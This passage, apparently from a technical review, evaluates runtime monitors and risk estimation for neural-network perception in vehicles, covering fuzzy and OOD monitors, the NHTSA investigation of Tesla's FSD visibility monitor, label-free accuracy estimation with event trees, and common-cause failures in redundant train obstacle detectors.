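Under several corruptions, the OOD monitor left no hazard because it rejected every image or nearly every image. Within each condition, it rejected correct and wrong outputs at about the same rate, so it was detecting the corruption rather than the errors. This still helps when the network is wrong on most of the corrupted images. Rejecting so many images is harder to justify in dense fog, where the network was right on 71% of the images but the monitor rejected 94% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice, but how rare they are depends on the operational profile.

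Under severe noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected nearly half of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. The covariance measures this kind of dependence. Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness to its close connection with the network, which makes it sensitive to the same disturbances. The weakness may also have a simpler cause, since noise can prevent the detector from drawing a box for the monitor to check.

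Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability cost of these monitors is still too high for safety-critical use.

### The fuzzy monitor

Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy monitor uses labelled images to learn the conditions in which the detector tends to miss objects. It raises an alarm when those conditions return, without examining the network or its output. Eight values describe each image: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, whether the image is blurry, whether it has low contrast, and scores for brightness, clearness and contrast.

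1. The researchers run the detector on labelled images and record whether it missed an object in each one.
2. The learning algorithm takes one image at a time. It first predicts whether the detector missed anything, which gives a running measure of accuracy, and then learns from the right answer.
3. If the conditions are similar to those of an existing group of images, called a data cloud, the algorithm updates that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. It also merges or removes groups that contribute little.
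4. Each group has a prototype $p_k$, which is the average of its conditions, and a rule. The rule states that if the conditions resemble the prototype, a certain weighted sum of the eight values predicts whether the detector will miss something.

The word "fuzzy" means that an image can belong to a group to some degree. For conditions $o$ and a group with spread $\sigma_k$, the degree is

$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \|o-p_k\|^2/\sigma_k^2}.$$

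It is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of one $\sigma_k$ and 0.2 at twice that distance.

Training produced ten groups, and the rules for two of them predicted misses. One group contained very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained some images of overcast city streets in daytime. Engineers can read these rules, look at a typical image for each group and exclude the conditions from the ODD, which they could not easily do with most learned monitors. However, two images with the same conditions always get the same verdict, even if the detector detects the car ahead in one and misses it in the other. In the experiment, the weather, scene and time of day came from the dataset's annotations, so a car would need another source for them.

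Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 street images and tested it on another 2,626, 87% of which were within the ODD. They compared it with three standard classifiers trained on the same data and with a monitor that raised alarms at random. They ran the comparison twice, first counting every image with a missed object as an error, then counting only misses that would lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The table gives safety gain, remaining hazard and availability cost, in that order.

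| Monitor | Any missed object | Hazardous misses only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% / 19.4% / 23.6% | 0.15% / 0.23% / 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% / 29.0% / 20.8% | 0.22% / 0.35% / 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% / 22.1% / 20.6% | 0.11% / 0.38% / 39.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% / 44.2% / 5.0% | 0.48% / 0.09% / 76.9% |
| Fuzzy | 1.8% / 39.7% / 1.4% | 0% / 0.50% / 3.2% |

The table supports Salvi and colleagues' claim that their fuzzy monitor preserved availability, but not their claim that it improved safety more than the alternatives. The monitor had the smallest safety gain in both comparisons and caught none of the hazardous misses. It rarely interrupted the system because it hardly ever raised an alarm.

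They attribute the small gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions and so leaves little for the monitor to catch. This explains the first comparison poorly, because the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining images. It is more plausible for hazardous misses, but there were only about a dozen of these, too few to rank the monitors.

The figures also fail some basic checks. Safety gain and remaining hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the first comparison the total ranges from 39.6% to 47.5%. A random monitor should flag the same share of wrong outputs as correct ones, yet the paper's random monitor flagged 51% of the wrong outputs and 39% of the correct ones. Only about 0.5% of the images contained a hazardous miss, whereas the paper's crash calculation uses a rate of 23%. An assessor should ask for the underlying counts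 before relying on any of these results.

### Alarms that come too late

Both experiments scored single images, so an alarm counted as a success even if a real vehicle would no longer have had time to react. In operation, the monitor must detect a problem and issue the alarm, the driver or fallback system must respond, and the vehicle must slow down, all in the time between the start of the problem and a possible collision.

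Suppose a car at 100 km/h is heading for a stopped car that its detector has missed because of sun glare. An attentive driver takes 2 seconds to react to the monitor's alarm and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 56 metres before the driver brakes and another 55 while stopping, so the alarm must come at least 111 metres before the stopped car, which is 4 seconds away at 100 km/h. If the alarm comes 1 second before impact, the car hits the stopped car before the driver brakes.

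A late alarm should therefore count as an undetected error. If the monitor catches 90% of misses but a third of those alarms come too late, it catches only 60% in time, and the remaining hazard in the train example rises from 0.4% to 1.6%.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

A US investigation of Tesla centres on late and missing alarms. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to remove radar from the system and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced what the investigators call a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

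The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. In its first request for information, NHTSA wrote that drivers might not have known they were responsible for deciding where and when the system was suitable.

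By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. The document opening this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the network and its monitor had failed at the same time.

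The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In its closing document for the first stage, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA has doubts about both the original monitor and the updated one. It also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labels kept it from identifying them consistently.

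Much of Tesla's response is not public. Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire answer, according to NHTSA's memo *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for data on eight incidents, Tesla argued that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works and how it investigates incidents. Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment on the March upgrade, according to Transport Topics.

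Tesla has been more confident in public. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Its website says that drivers must actively supervise FSD and the system does not make the car autonomous. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA quotes both and asks whether such statements match what the system can do.

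In the same letter, NHTSA asks for most of the figures needed to judge the monitor. It requests the true and false alarms, the undetected cases and the correct non-alarms for two versions, along with their thresholds and any changes to them. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, whether this made the monitor miss more, and why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. The change to the warning could make drivers slower to respond even if the monitor detected problems as quickly as before.

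NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer, and no outcome appears to have become public by early October. NHTSA has not concluded that the system has a defect. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would end by September 2027. NHTSA then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail when a warning is needed, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Investigators found these cases because the cars had crashed, so the sample leaves out every occasion when the monitor warned in time. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help but would not show how much of the driving was in poor visibility.

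### What a sound evaluation contains

Before the test, engineers should fix the network version, the monitor's threshold, the definition of an error and the latest time at which an alarm is still useful. The test data should consist of whole encounters that were not used to design the network or the monitor, from locations that appear in neither training set. They should cover every threat in the safety analysis, including ordinary conditions in which the network still makes mistakes.

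The results should give the safety gain, remaining hazard and loss of availability for each condition, along with the number of errors behind each figure. Engineers can then weight the conditions by the operational profile and calculate confidence bounds. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 misses, the upper 95% bound on the share it fails to catch is about 16%, so the remaining hazard in the train example could be 0.66% rather than 0.4%.

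An evaluation must compare the monitor with random alarms at the same rate and with the simplest alternative to the monitor. A developer could often catch some of the same misses by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, or avoid them by excluding fog from the operational design domain (ODD). If either change leaves the same remaining hazard as the monitor but has smaller drawbacks, the monitor isn't worth its false alarms.

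The last part of the test should include the fallback, whether that is an automatic brake or a human. If the monitor warns a driver, engineers should measure how many drivers notice the warning and how quickly they act, both in a short trial and after hours of uneventful driving. Engineers have to repeat the whole test when they retrain the network, but only the relevant part when they change a threshold or the way the warning looks or sounds.

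## Estimating accuracy and risk during operation

Once a vehicle is in service, nobody labels its images as they arrive, so engineers can't count the perception component's errors directly. They can, however, track how often the runtime monitor raises alarms. If alarms become more frequent, conditions have probably moved away from the training data. Engineers can then estimate the network's current accuracy if they know its accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

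### From the alarm rate to accuracy

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025; published in ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology in 2026) turns this idea into a method. The method uses an event tree, a diagram that starts from an event and branches forward into its possible consequences, whereas a fault tree works backwards from a hazard.

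The simpler of their two trees splits the images into ordinary and shifted ones, and then splits each group into correct and wrong answers. Adding up the paths that end in a correct answer gives the overall accuracy:

$$A = (1-s)\,a_0 + s\,a_1.$$

Here $s$ is the shift rate, the share of images that come from shifted conditions, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the network's accuracies on ordinary and shifted images. Engineers measure both accuracies on labelled images before release, so they only have to estimate $s$ during operation. If they have no shifted images, they can make some, for example by adding noise.

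The alarm rate $t$ is not the same as $s$, because the monitor, here an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, makes errors. It flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the shifted images and leaves alone a share TNR (the true negative rate) of the ordinary ones, so

$$t = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot s + (1-\mathrm{TNR})(1-s).$$

Solving for $s$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

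$$s = \frac{t-(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}.$$

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90% of shifted images and correctly passes 90% of ordinary ones, and it raises an alarm on 26% of all images. The proportion of shifted images is then $(0.26-0.1)/0.8 = 0.2$. If the network's accuracy is 0.94 on ordinary images and 0.25 on shifted ones, its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.80$. An engineer who relied on the benchmark result would overestimate it as 0.94.

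The estimate is uncertain when it rests on few verdicts. With 100 independent verdicts, the standard error of the shift rate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74/100}}{0.8} \approx 0.055,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 31%, and the interval for the accuracy from 0.73 to 0.88. A weak monitor makes this much worse. If both of its rates were 0.61, the denominator would be 0.22 instead of 0.8, and the standard error would be about 0.23. The formula can also give a negative shift rate, which happens here whenever fewer than 10% of images trigger an alarm. Engineers can treat that as zero.

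### Adding the fallback to the tree

If an alarm triggers a fallback, the outcome also depends on whether the monitor noticed the shift. The larger tree therefore has another level. With the figures above, and assuming that the network is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged images in the same conditions, it gives these shares of all images:

| Conditions | Monitor | Network correct | Network wrong |
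|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No alarm | 67.7% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary | Alarm | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Shifted | No alarm | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Shifted | Alarm | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The vehicle acts on the 74% of outputs that trigger no alarm, and about 92% of these are correct. The fallback takes over for the other 26%, although the network would have been right on nearly half of them. Undetected errors make up 5.8% of all outputs, and most occur in ordinary conditions, where a better shift detector would not help.

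A monitor may flag difficult images more often, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measure the network's accuracy separately for each combination of conditions and verdict. They assign zero probability to any combination that never occurs in the calibration data, which is risky in a safety application. For example, if the monitor flagged all 50 shifted images in that data, it could still miss up to 6% of such images under the $3/n$ bound.

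### Tests on five datasets

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on four classification datasets and one medical image segmentation dataset. For each dataset, they trained a network on images from some conditions and treated the remaining conditions as shifted. They tried up to six OOD detectors on each dataset and used the best one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the detector's true positive and true negative rates, so 0.5 is chance.

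| Dataset | What changes | Best detector's balanced accuracy | Network's accuracy, ordinary | Network's accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Surroundings of the object | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.24–0.27 |
| CCT | Location of a wildlife camera | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Polyps | Hospital and equipment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.74 |
| Office-Home | Photograph, artwork or clip art | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.11–0.30 |

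To simulate operation, they built streams of images with shift rates from 0 to 1 and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The event tree's estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The baseline estimate was the accuracy on unshifted validation images, which stays the same whatever happens in operation. The event tree did better than this baseline when shifts were frequent, often by a factor of ten or more, but offered little or no improvement when they were rare.

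This follows from the formula for $A$, which gives the baseline an error of $s(a_0 - a_1)$, or about $0.69\,s$ on NICO++. That error is 0.007 at a shift rate of 1%, less than the event tree's typical error, and 0.35 at a shift rate of 50%. On a dataset like this one, the event tree becomes more accurate than the baseline at a shift rate somewhere between 1% and 15%, depending on how well the detector works.

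These results are optimistic, like many published monitor results, because the researchers chose the detector using the same shifts that they used in the streams. The detector that performed best on Office-31 had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 on NICO++, which makes it almost useless for the correction.

The streams were also simpler than real video. The researchers grouped images into batches of 1 to 64, each either all ordinary or all shifted. Larger batches made shifts easier to detect but did not always improve the accuracy estimate. When the researchers mixed ordinary and shifted images in a batch, the errors grew so much that processing images one at a time was generally better. A train leaving a tunnel in the middle of a batch would produce such a mixture.

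For batches, "accuracy" also means something different. A batch counts as correct unless the network does as badly on it as on the worst 1% of ordinary batches, so the estimate is the share of batches on which the network performs roughly as usual, not the share of images it gets right.

### Attaching costs to the outcomes

Engineers can turn an event tree into a risk estimate by giving each outcome a cost. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did this for the polyp network, which outlines growths in images from inside the bowel. When the monitor raises an alarm, a clinician examines the image instead.

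| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Network finds the polyp, no alarm | $635 |
| Alarm, and the network would have been wrong | $1,905 |
| Alarm, but the network would have been right | $1,955 |
| Network fails to find the polyp, no alarm | $6,735 |

The cost of every outcome includes $635 for the examination, and a missed polyp adds $6,100 in lifetime costs. Clinicians also miss polyps, and the $1,955 figure implies a miss rate of about 22%. A justified alarm costs $50 less because the image is useful for further training.

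The researchers set the highest tolerable risk at $1,925, the cost of always calling a clinician. Without the monitor, the expected cost is $635 plus $6,100 times the network's error rate, so it exceeds this limit when the network is wrong on more than about 21% of images. In the simulation, this happened at a shift rate of about 0.4. With the monitor, the cost stayed below the limit until the shift rate reached about 0.9.

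The costs are illustrative, although most come from US clinical figures, and the crossing points depend heavily on them. If clinicians overlooked 10% of polyps instead of 22%, always calling a clinician would cost about $1,245. The network, which is wrong on 13% of ordinary images, would then never be worth using without a monitor. The table also doesn't include a cost for false detections.

The method's cost estimates were close to the true costs for the system with a monitor. For the system without one, the method considerably underestimated the cost at high shift rates, when an operator would need to know that the network had become too risky to use.

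Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also used the tree to decide what to improve. With these costs, making the detector more accurate reduced the risk more than an equal improvement to the network. They note that a better network may also make shifts easier to detect.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

During operation, the method measures only the alarm rate. It takes the two accuracies and the monitor's two rates from calibration and assumes that they stay constant.

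The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows what can happen when they do not. Their OOD monitor raised alarms on about 19% of uncorrupted images, 40% of images with light fog and 95% of those with dense fog. If engineers calibrate the method on dense fog and the aircraft then meets only light fog, the estimated shift rate is $(0.40-0.19)/(0.95-0.19) \approx 0.28$, although every image is foggy. The accuracy estimate is still nearly right, at 77% against a true 76%, because light fog causes fewer errors as well as fewer alarms than dense fog.

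With severe brightening, the two do not cancel out. The monitor flags every image, so the estimated shift rate is 100% and the estimated accuracy is 71%, the figure for dense fog, but the true accuracy is 39%. No amount of operating data would reveal this mistake, because the calibration images did not resemble the new shift. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the shifted branch into several levels of expected accuracy.

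The number of recent verdicts in the calculation, called the window, is a compromise between speed and certainty. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 independent verdicts cuts the standard error from 0.055 to 0.017. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. But at 10 frames a second, 1,000 verdicts take 100 seconds to collect, and a train at 120 km/h covers 3.3 km in that time. If the train runs into fog, the estimate will reflect only half of the change after 50 seconds. A long window is suitable for deciding whether to keep a network in service, but the train still has to react to individual alarms or very short runs of them.

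For an obstacle detector, engineers should put miss rates into the tree instead of overall accuracies, because accuracy hardly reflects missed obstacles when most images show an empty track. If the network misses 2% of obstacles in ordinary conditions and 30% in shifted ones, a shift rate of 20% gives an overall miss rate of 7.6%, assuming obstacles are equally common in both conditions. If obstacles are twice as common in shifted conditions, for example because storms leave fallen trees on the track as well as degrading the images, the overall miss rate is 11.3%.

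The method can show that a network has got much worse, but it cannot confirm failure rates as low as the train requires. Suppose there is no shift, and the monitor's true negative rate is 0.899 instead of the 0.9 that engineers measured. The estimated shift rate is then about 0.001 instead of 0, and with the accuracies of 0.94 and 0.25, the estimated accuracy is off by nearly 0.001 too. This error is about 700 times the train's limit of 1.2 dangerous misses per million demands. Measuring the true negative rate with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 90,000 independent images. A standard error of one in a million would take 90 billion, far more than the 2.5 million failure-free demands needed in a direct test.

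Engineers also have to check whether the calibration still holds. In their earlier framework for runtime verification, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend logging the data and the monitor's verdicts, looking for failures the monitor did not detect, and recalibrating it at set intervals as part of maintenance.

### Other estimates without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy from the network's confidence scores instead of from alarms. The simplest uses the average score as the estimate, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this tends to overestimate performance under distributional shift, because networks often remain confident when wrong.

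Average thresholded confidence is less sensitive to a few extreme scores. Engineers choose a threshold so that the share of validation images scoring below it equals the network's error rate on those images. If the network is wrong on 6% of validation images, 6% of their scores fall below the threshold. If 20% of scores in operation fall below it, engineers estimate an accuracy of 80%. The method still fails if a shift changes how the scores relate to errors.

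Engineers can also estimate a network's error rate by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree. But networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so this estimate can be too low. Suppose two obstacle classifiers are each wrong on 20% of images, and both are wrong on 15%. They disagree on only 10% of images, which is half of each classifier's true error rate.

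Zang and colleagues propose an alternative based on optimal transport. They estimate the network's error rate as the amount of probability that would have to move between classes for its output probabilities in operation to match the mix of labels in the training data. On public radar recordings, this consistently gave better estimates than the earlier methods. However, it could be badly misleading on a railway. If half of the training images contained obstacles and almost none in operation did, a perfect network would appear to be wrong about half of the time.

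*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy by correcting confidence scores separately for each class and combining several kinds of score. On three classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at different institutions, the accuracy estimates were wrong by 3.09 percentage points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best earlier method. The estimates of sensitivity, the share of real cases in each class that the network finds, were wrong by 15.84 points. Sensitivity matters more than accuracy for an obstacle detector because it is 1 minus the miss rate.

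*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates an object detector's accuracy from the many overlapping candidate boxes it produces before discarding all but the most confident ones. If the candidates around a confident final box are also confident, the detection is probably right. If a final box has low confidence and lies close to the centre of its candidates, it probably contains no object. Yoo and colleagues calculate both properties for images with artificial fog, noise and other corruptions, and fit a linear formula that predicts mean average precision from the two properties.

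They tested the formula mainly on driving datasets not used to fit it. The typical error was 4.61 points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians, compared with 6.94 and 6.03 for the best earlier methods. (The paper's text gives 5.03 and 3.60, but the rows of its tables average to the lower figures.) These errors are not small, since the detectors' true scores in the corrupted vehicle datasets ranged from near 0 to about 40. The method also has nothing to measure when the detector produces no candidate box for an object.

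Other approaches work on whole datasets. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate model to predict a network's accuracy from a description of how the new data differ from the network's training data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which applies the same kind of weights used for conformal scores to labelled test results. This method again assumes that the correct answer for a given image has not changed.

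All such methods need an assumption like this. Two railway lines could produce identical images and network outputs, even though a grey patch in the images is a shadow on one line and a boulder on the other. The network's accuracy would differ between the lines, but no method could detect the difference from unlabelled data alone. Li and colleagues state that no general guarantee is possible without assumptions, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

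A small labelled sample is often better evidence than an estimate made without labels. If engineers label 200 randomly chosen images and the network is right on 80% of them, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. This is about as good as the best results above, and it requires no assumption about how conditions have changed. The main advantage of estimating without labels is speed, since it can reveal a sharp drop in accuracy within minutes. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared their event tree only with ordinary evaluation, so it is unclear whether it performs better than confidence-based methods.

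### Risk in the current driving situation

The review *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) explains that dynamic risk assessment estimates the risk of the current situation while the car is driving, because the danger of an error depends on the situation. Conventional safety engineering instead assumes the worst case in advance, which can make a car drive much more cautiously than most situations require.

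In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) propose calculating this risk with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Many earlier methods predict other road users' behaviour only from their motion. SINADRA also includes reasons for that behaviour, according to *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021), which describes a software version. For example, a car in the next lane might cut in during 1% of ordinary encounters, but 10% of those just before a motorway exit. A system that takes the exit into account can leave a larger gap before the other car starts to move sideways. Reich and Trapp want the monitor to balance the remaining risk against driving performance, especially in situations that are not the worst case.

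*ReSonAte* (2021) accounts for failures of the vehicle's own components. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which place a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The measures meant to stop the hazard from developing are placed along the paths from cause to consequence. The framework updates the probabilities along these paths using the state of the system and its surroundings, so a monitor's alarm about a suspected distributional shift can raise the estimated chance of an accident.

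More recent work follows a similar pattern. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a simulated valet-parking system to demonstrate a Bayesian network that calculates a confidence value from the weather, road type and car's speed. Engineers set the network's probabilities from expert judgement or simulation, so a precise-looking confidence value may rest on rough guesses.

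*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and calculates the probability from the car's uncertainty about where other road users are. Suppose the car estimates that a cyclist is 1.5 metres outside its path. If the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that the cyclist is in the path is 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance is 6.7%, about 50 times as high. A planner that limits the risk will therefore keep a larger distance when perception is less certain.

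However, a cyclist missed by the perception component has no estimated position and adds nothing to the calculated risk. Dynamic risk assessment can therefore underestimate risk most when perception is at its worst. An estimated miss rate from the event tree could partly correct this, for example by slowing the car as the shift rate rises, but that estimate has its own errors. The safest arrangement is to let the runtime estimate tighten the vehicle's approved limits but never loosen them. This gives up much of the performance that Reich and Trapp hoped to gain, since the vehicle could no longer relax its worst-case assumptions when the road looked clear.

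## From perception errors to the hazard rate of the whole system

One wrong output from a network does not always endanger the vehicle. If the network misses an obstacle, another channel may detect it, or the network may detect it in the next frame. Engineers therefore need a model that converts error rates into a hazard rate for the whole system. Models of redundant channels usually assume that the channels fail independently, and models of behaviour over time usually assume that errors in successive steps are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the calculated hazard rate can be far too low.

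### Six channels on a train

Gleirscher and colleagues build the freight train's obstacle detector from three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. A voter compares the three modules and brakes the train as soon as their outputs differ. The detector therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

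Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ of them, and the hazard rate with three modules is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}.$$

| Modules | Probability of a miss per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 2 | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
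| 3 | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |

Two modules would narrowly fail to meet the train's tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, while three are about 300 times better than it requires. (For one module, the paper prints $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. That roughly fits one demand a day, not the two it assumes elsewhere. The mistake does not affect the final figure.)

Gleirscher and colleagues leave the miss probabilities as variables in their model, so engineers can insert better figures. Much of the result comes from assuming that the channels miss obstacles independently. Under that assumption, even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the calculated rate would be $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which still meets the limit.

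This design causes more unnecessary braking, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel falsely detected an obstacle once a week, the train would stop for no reason almost once a day.

### How few shared misses it takes

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. On the train, six cameras look at the same track in the same weather. The networks may also have learned from similar images.

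A simple way to include such failures is to assume that a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses is common to all the channels, while the rest are independent. With a miss probability of $p$ per channel, the probability that all six miss an obstacle is approximately

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^6.$$

For the train, $p$ is 0.04, and the first term quickly dominates.

| Share of misses common to all six channels | Probability of a miss per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
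|---|---|---|
| None | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 1 in 33,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.1% | $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10% | $4.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

One shared miss in 33,000 is enough to reach the limit. If 10% of misses are shared, six channels together still miss a tenth as often as one, and adding more channels of the same kind would hardly help.

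Even without a shared fault, the channels can miss the same obstacle too often if some obstacles are harder than others for all of them. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, such as one with a dark obstacle at dusk, each channel independently has a 50% chance of missing the obstacle. All six then miss it with probability $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. These encounters alone contribute $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ misses per demand, 13 times the limit. They would be difficult to notice in a test of a single channel, because they add only 0.05 percentage points to its miss rate.

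### Can engineers show that the channels are independent?

In the statistical test that Gleirscher and colleagues propose, an algorithm finds the pixels in each test image that were essential to each channel's answer. Engineers then use a chi-squared test, a standard check for association, to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply their probabilities.

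That conclusion doesn't follow, because the test compares the reasons for the channels' answers, not how often both are wrong. Two channels could rely on different parts of the image and still both miss a grey boulder. The test could also reject a good pair, since two channels that correctly detect a boulder should both rely on the pixels that show it.

Counting joint misses would be more direct. If two channels each miss 400 obstacles in 10,000 encounters, we would expect about 16 joint misses if they were independent. A count of 80 would be strong evidence against independence, but a low count would be much weaker evidence for it. Even if none of one channel's 400 misses were common to all six channels, the $3/n$ bound would still allow 0.75% of its misses to be shared, about 250 times the limit of one in 33,000. As with the runtime monitor, showing that the share is within that limit would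 take as many encounters as testing the complete detector directly. Redundancy therefore does not avoid the need for a large test unless engineers have other good evidence of independence.

Gleirscher and colleagues report no counts of joint misses, either for differently trained networks or for a network paired with conventional image processing. They therefore offer no measurements to support the most important assumption behind their calculated hazard rate.

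They treat bad weather separately. They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera, but expect at least one channel in a module to detect the conditions and stop the train. A camera would detect fog because successive images are identical and show no discernible shapes, and snow or a sandstorm because the image looks like white noise. This may work in very dense fog, but in lighter fog the camera could still show the nearest sleepers clearly while a boulder 300 metres away was invisible. Tesla's visibility monitor failed to detect such conditions in several crashes, so it isn't safe to assume that a system will detect them.

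Adding different types of sensor should help more than adding cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, and combining the results from the sensors that still work. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness would no longer be a common cause of misses across all channels. Thick fog may still be a common cause. Engineers would have to estimate the share of joint misses separately for each such cause.

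EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so this calculation cannot justify certification under the existing railway standards alone. Gleirscher and colleagues instead turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows the failure model to include errors left by imperfect training. Somewhat inconsistently, they also use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the detector need not recognise a simultaneous fault in all three modules. But the hazard they are analysing is that all three modules miss the same obstacle, which can happen without any hardware fault.

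### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Redundancy calculations, which treat each encounter as a single event, are too simple for a system that steers continuously, because each error changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) represents the camera and the network as a table of probabilities to account for this.

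They study an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. As in the taxiing study by He and colleagues, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading; here the network is called TaxiNet. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The system fails if the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

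1. The researchers divide the taxiway into five bands and the heading into left, straight and right.
2. They run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it reads each true state as each possible state. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. They divide each count by its row total to get a probability. For example, TaxiNet read the heading as left in 2,139 of the 7,035 images in which it was straight, so the probability of that error is 0.304.
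4. They combine these probabilities with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.
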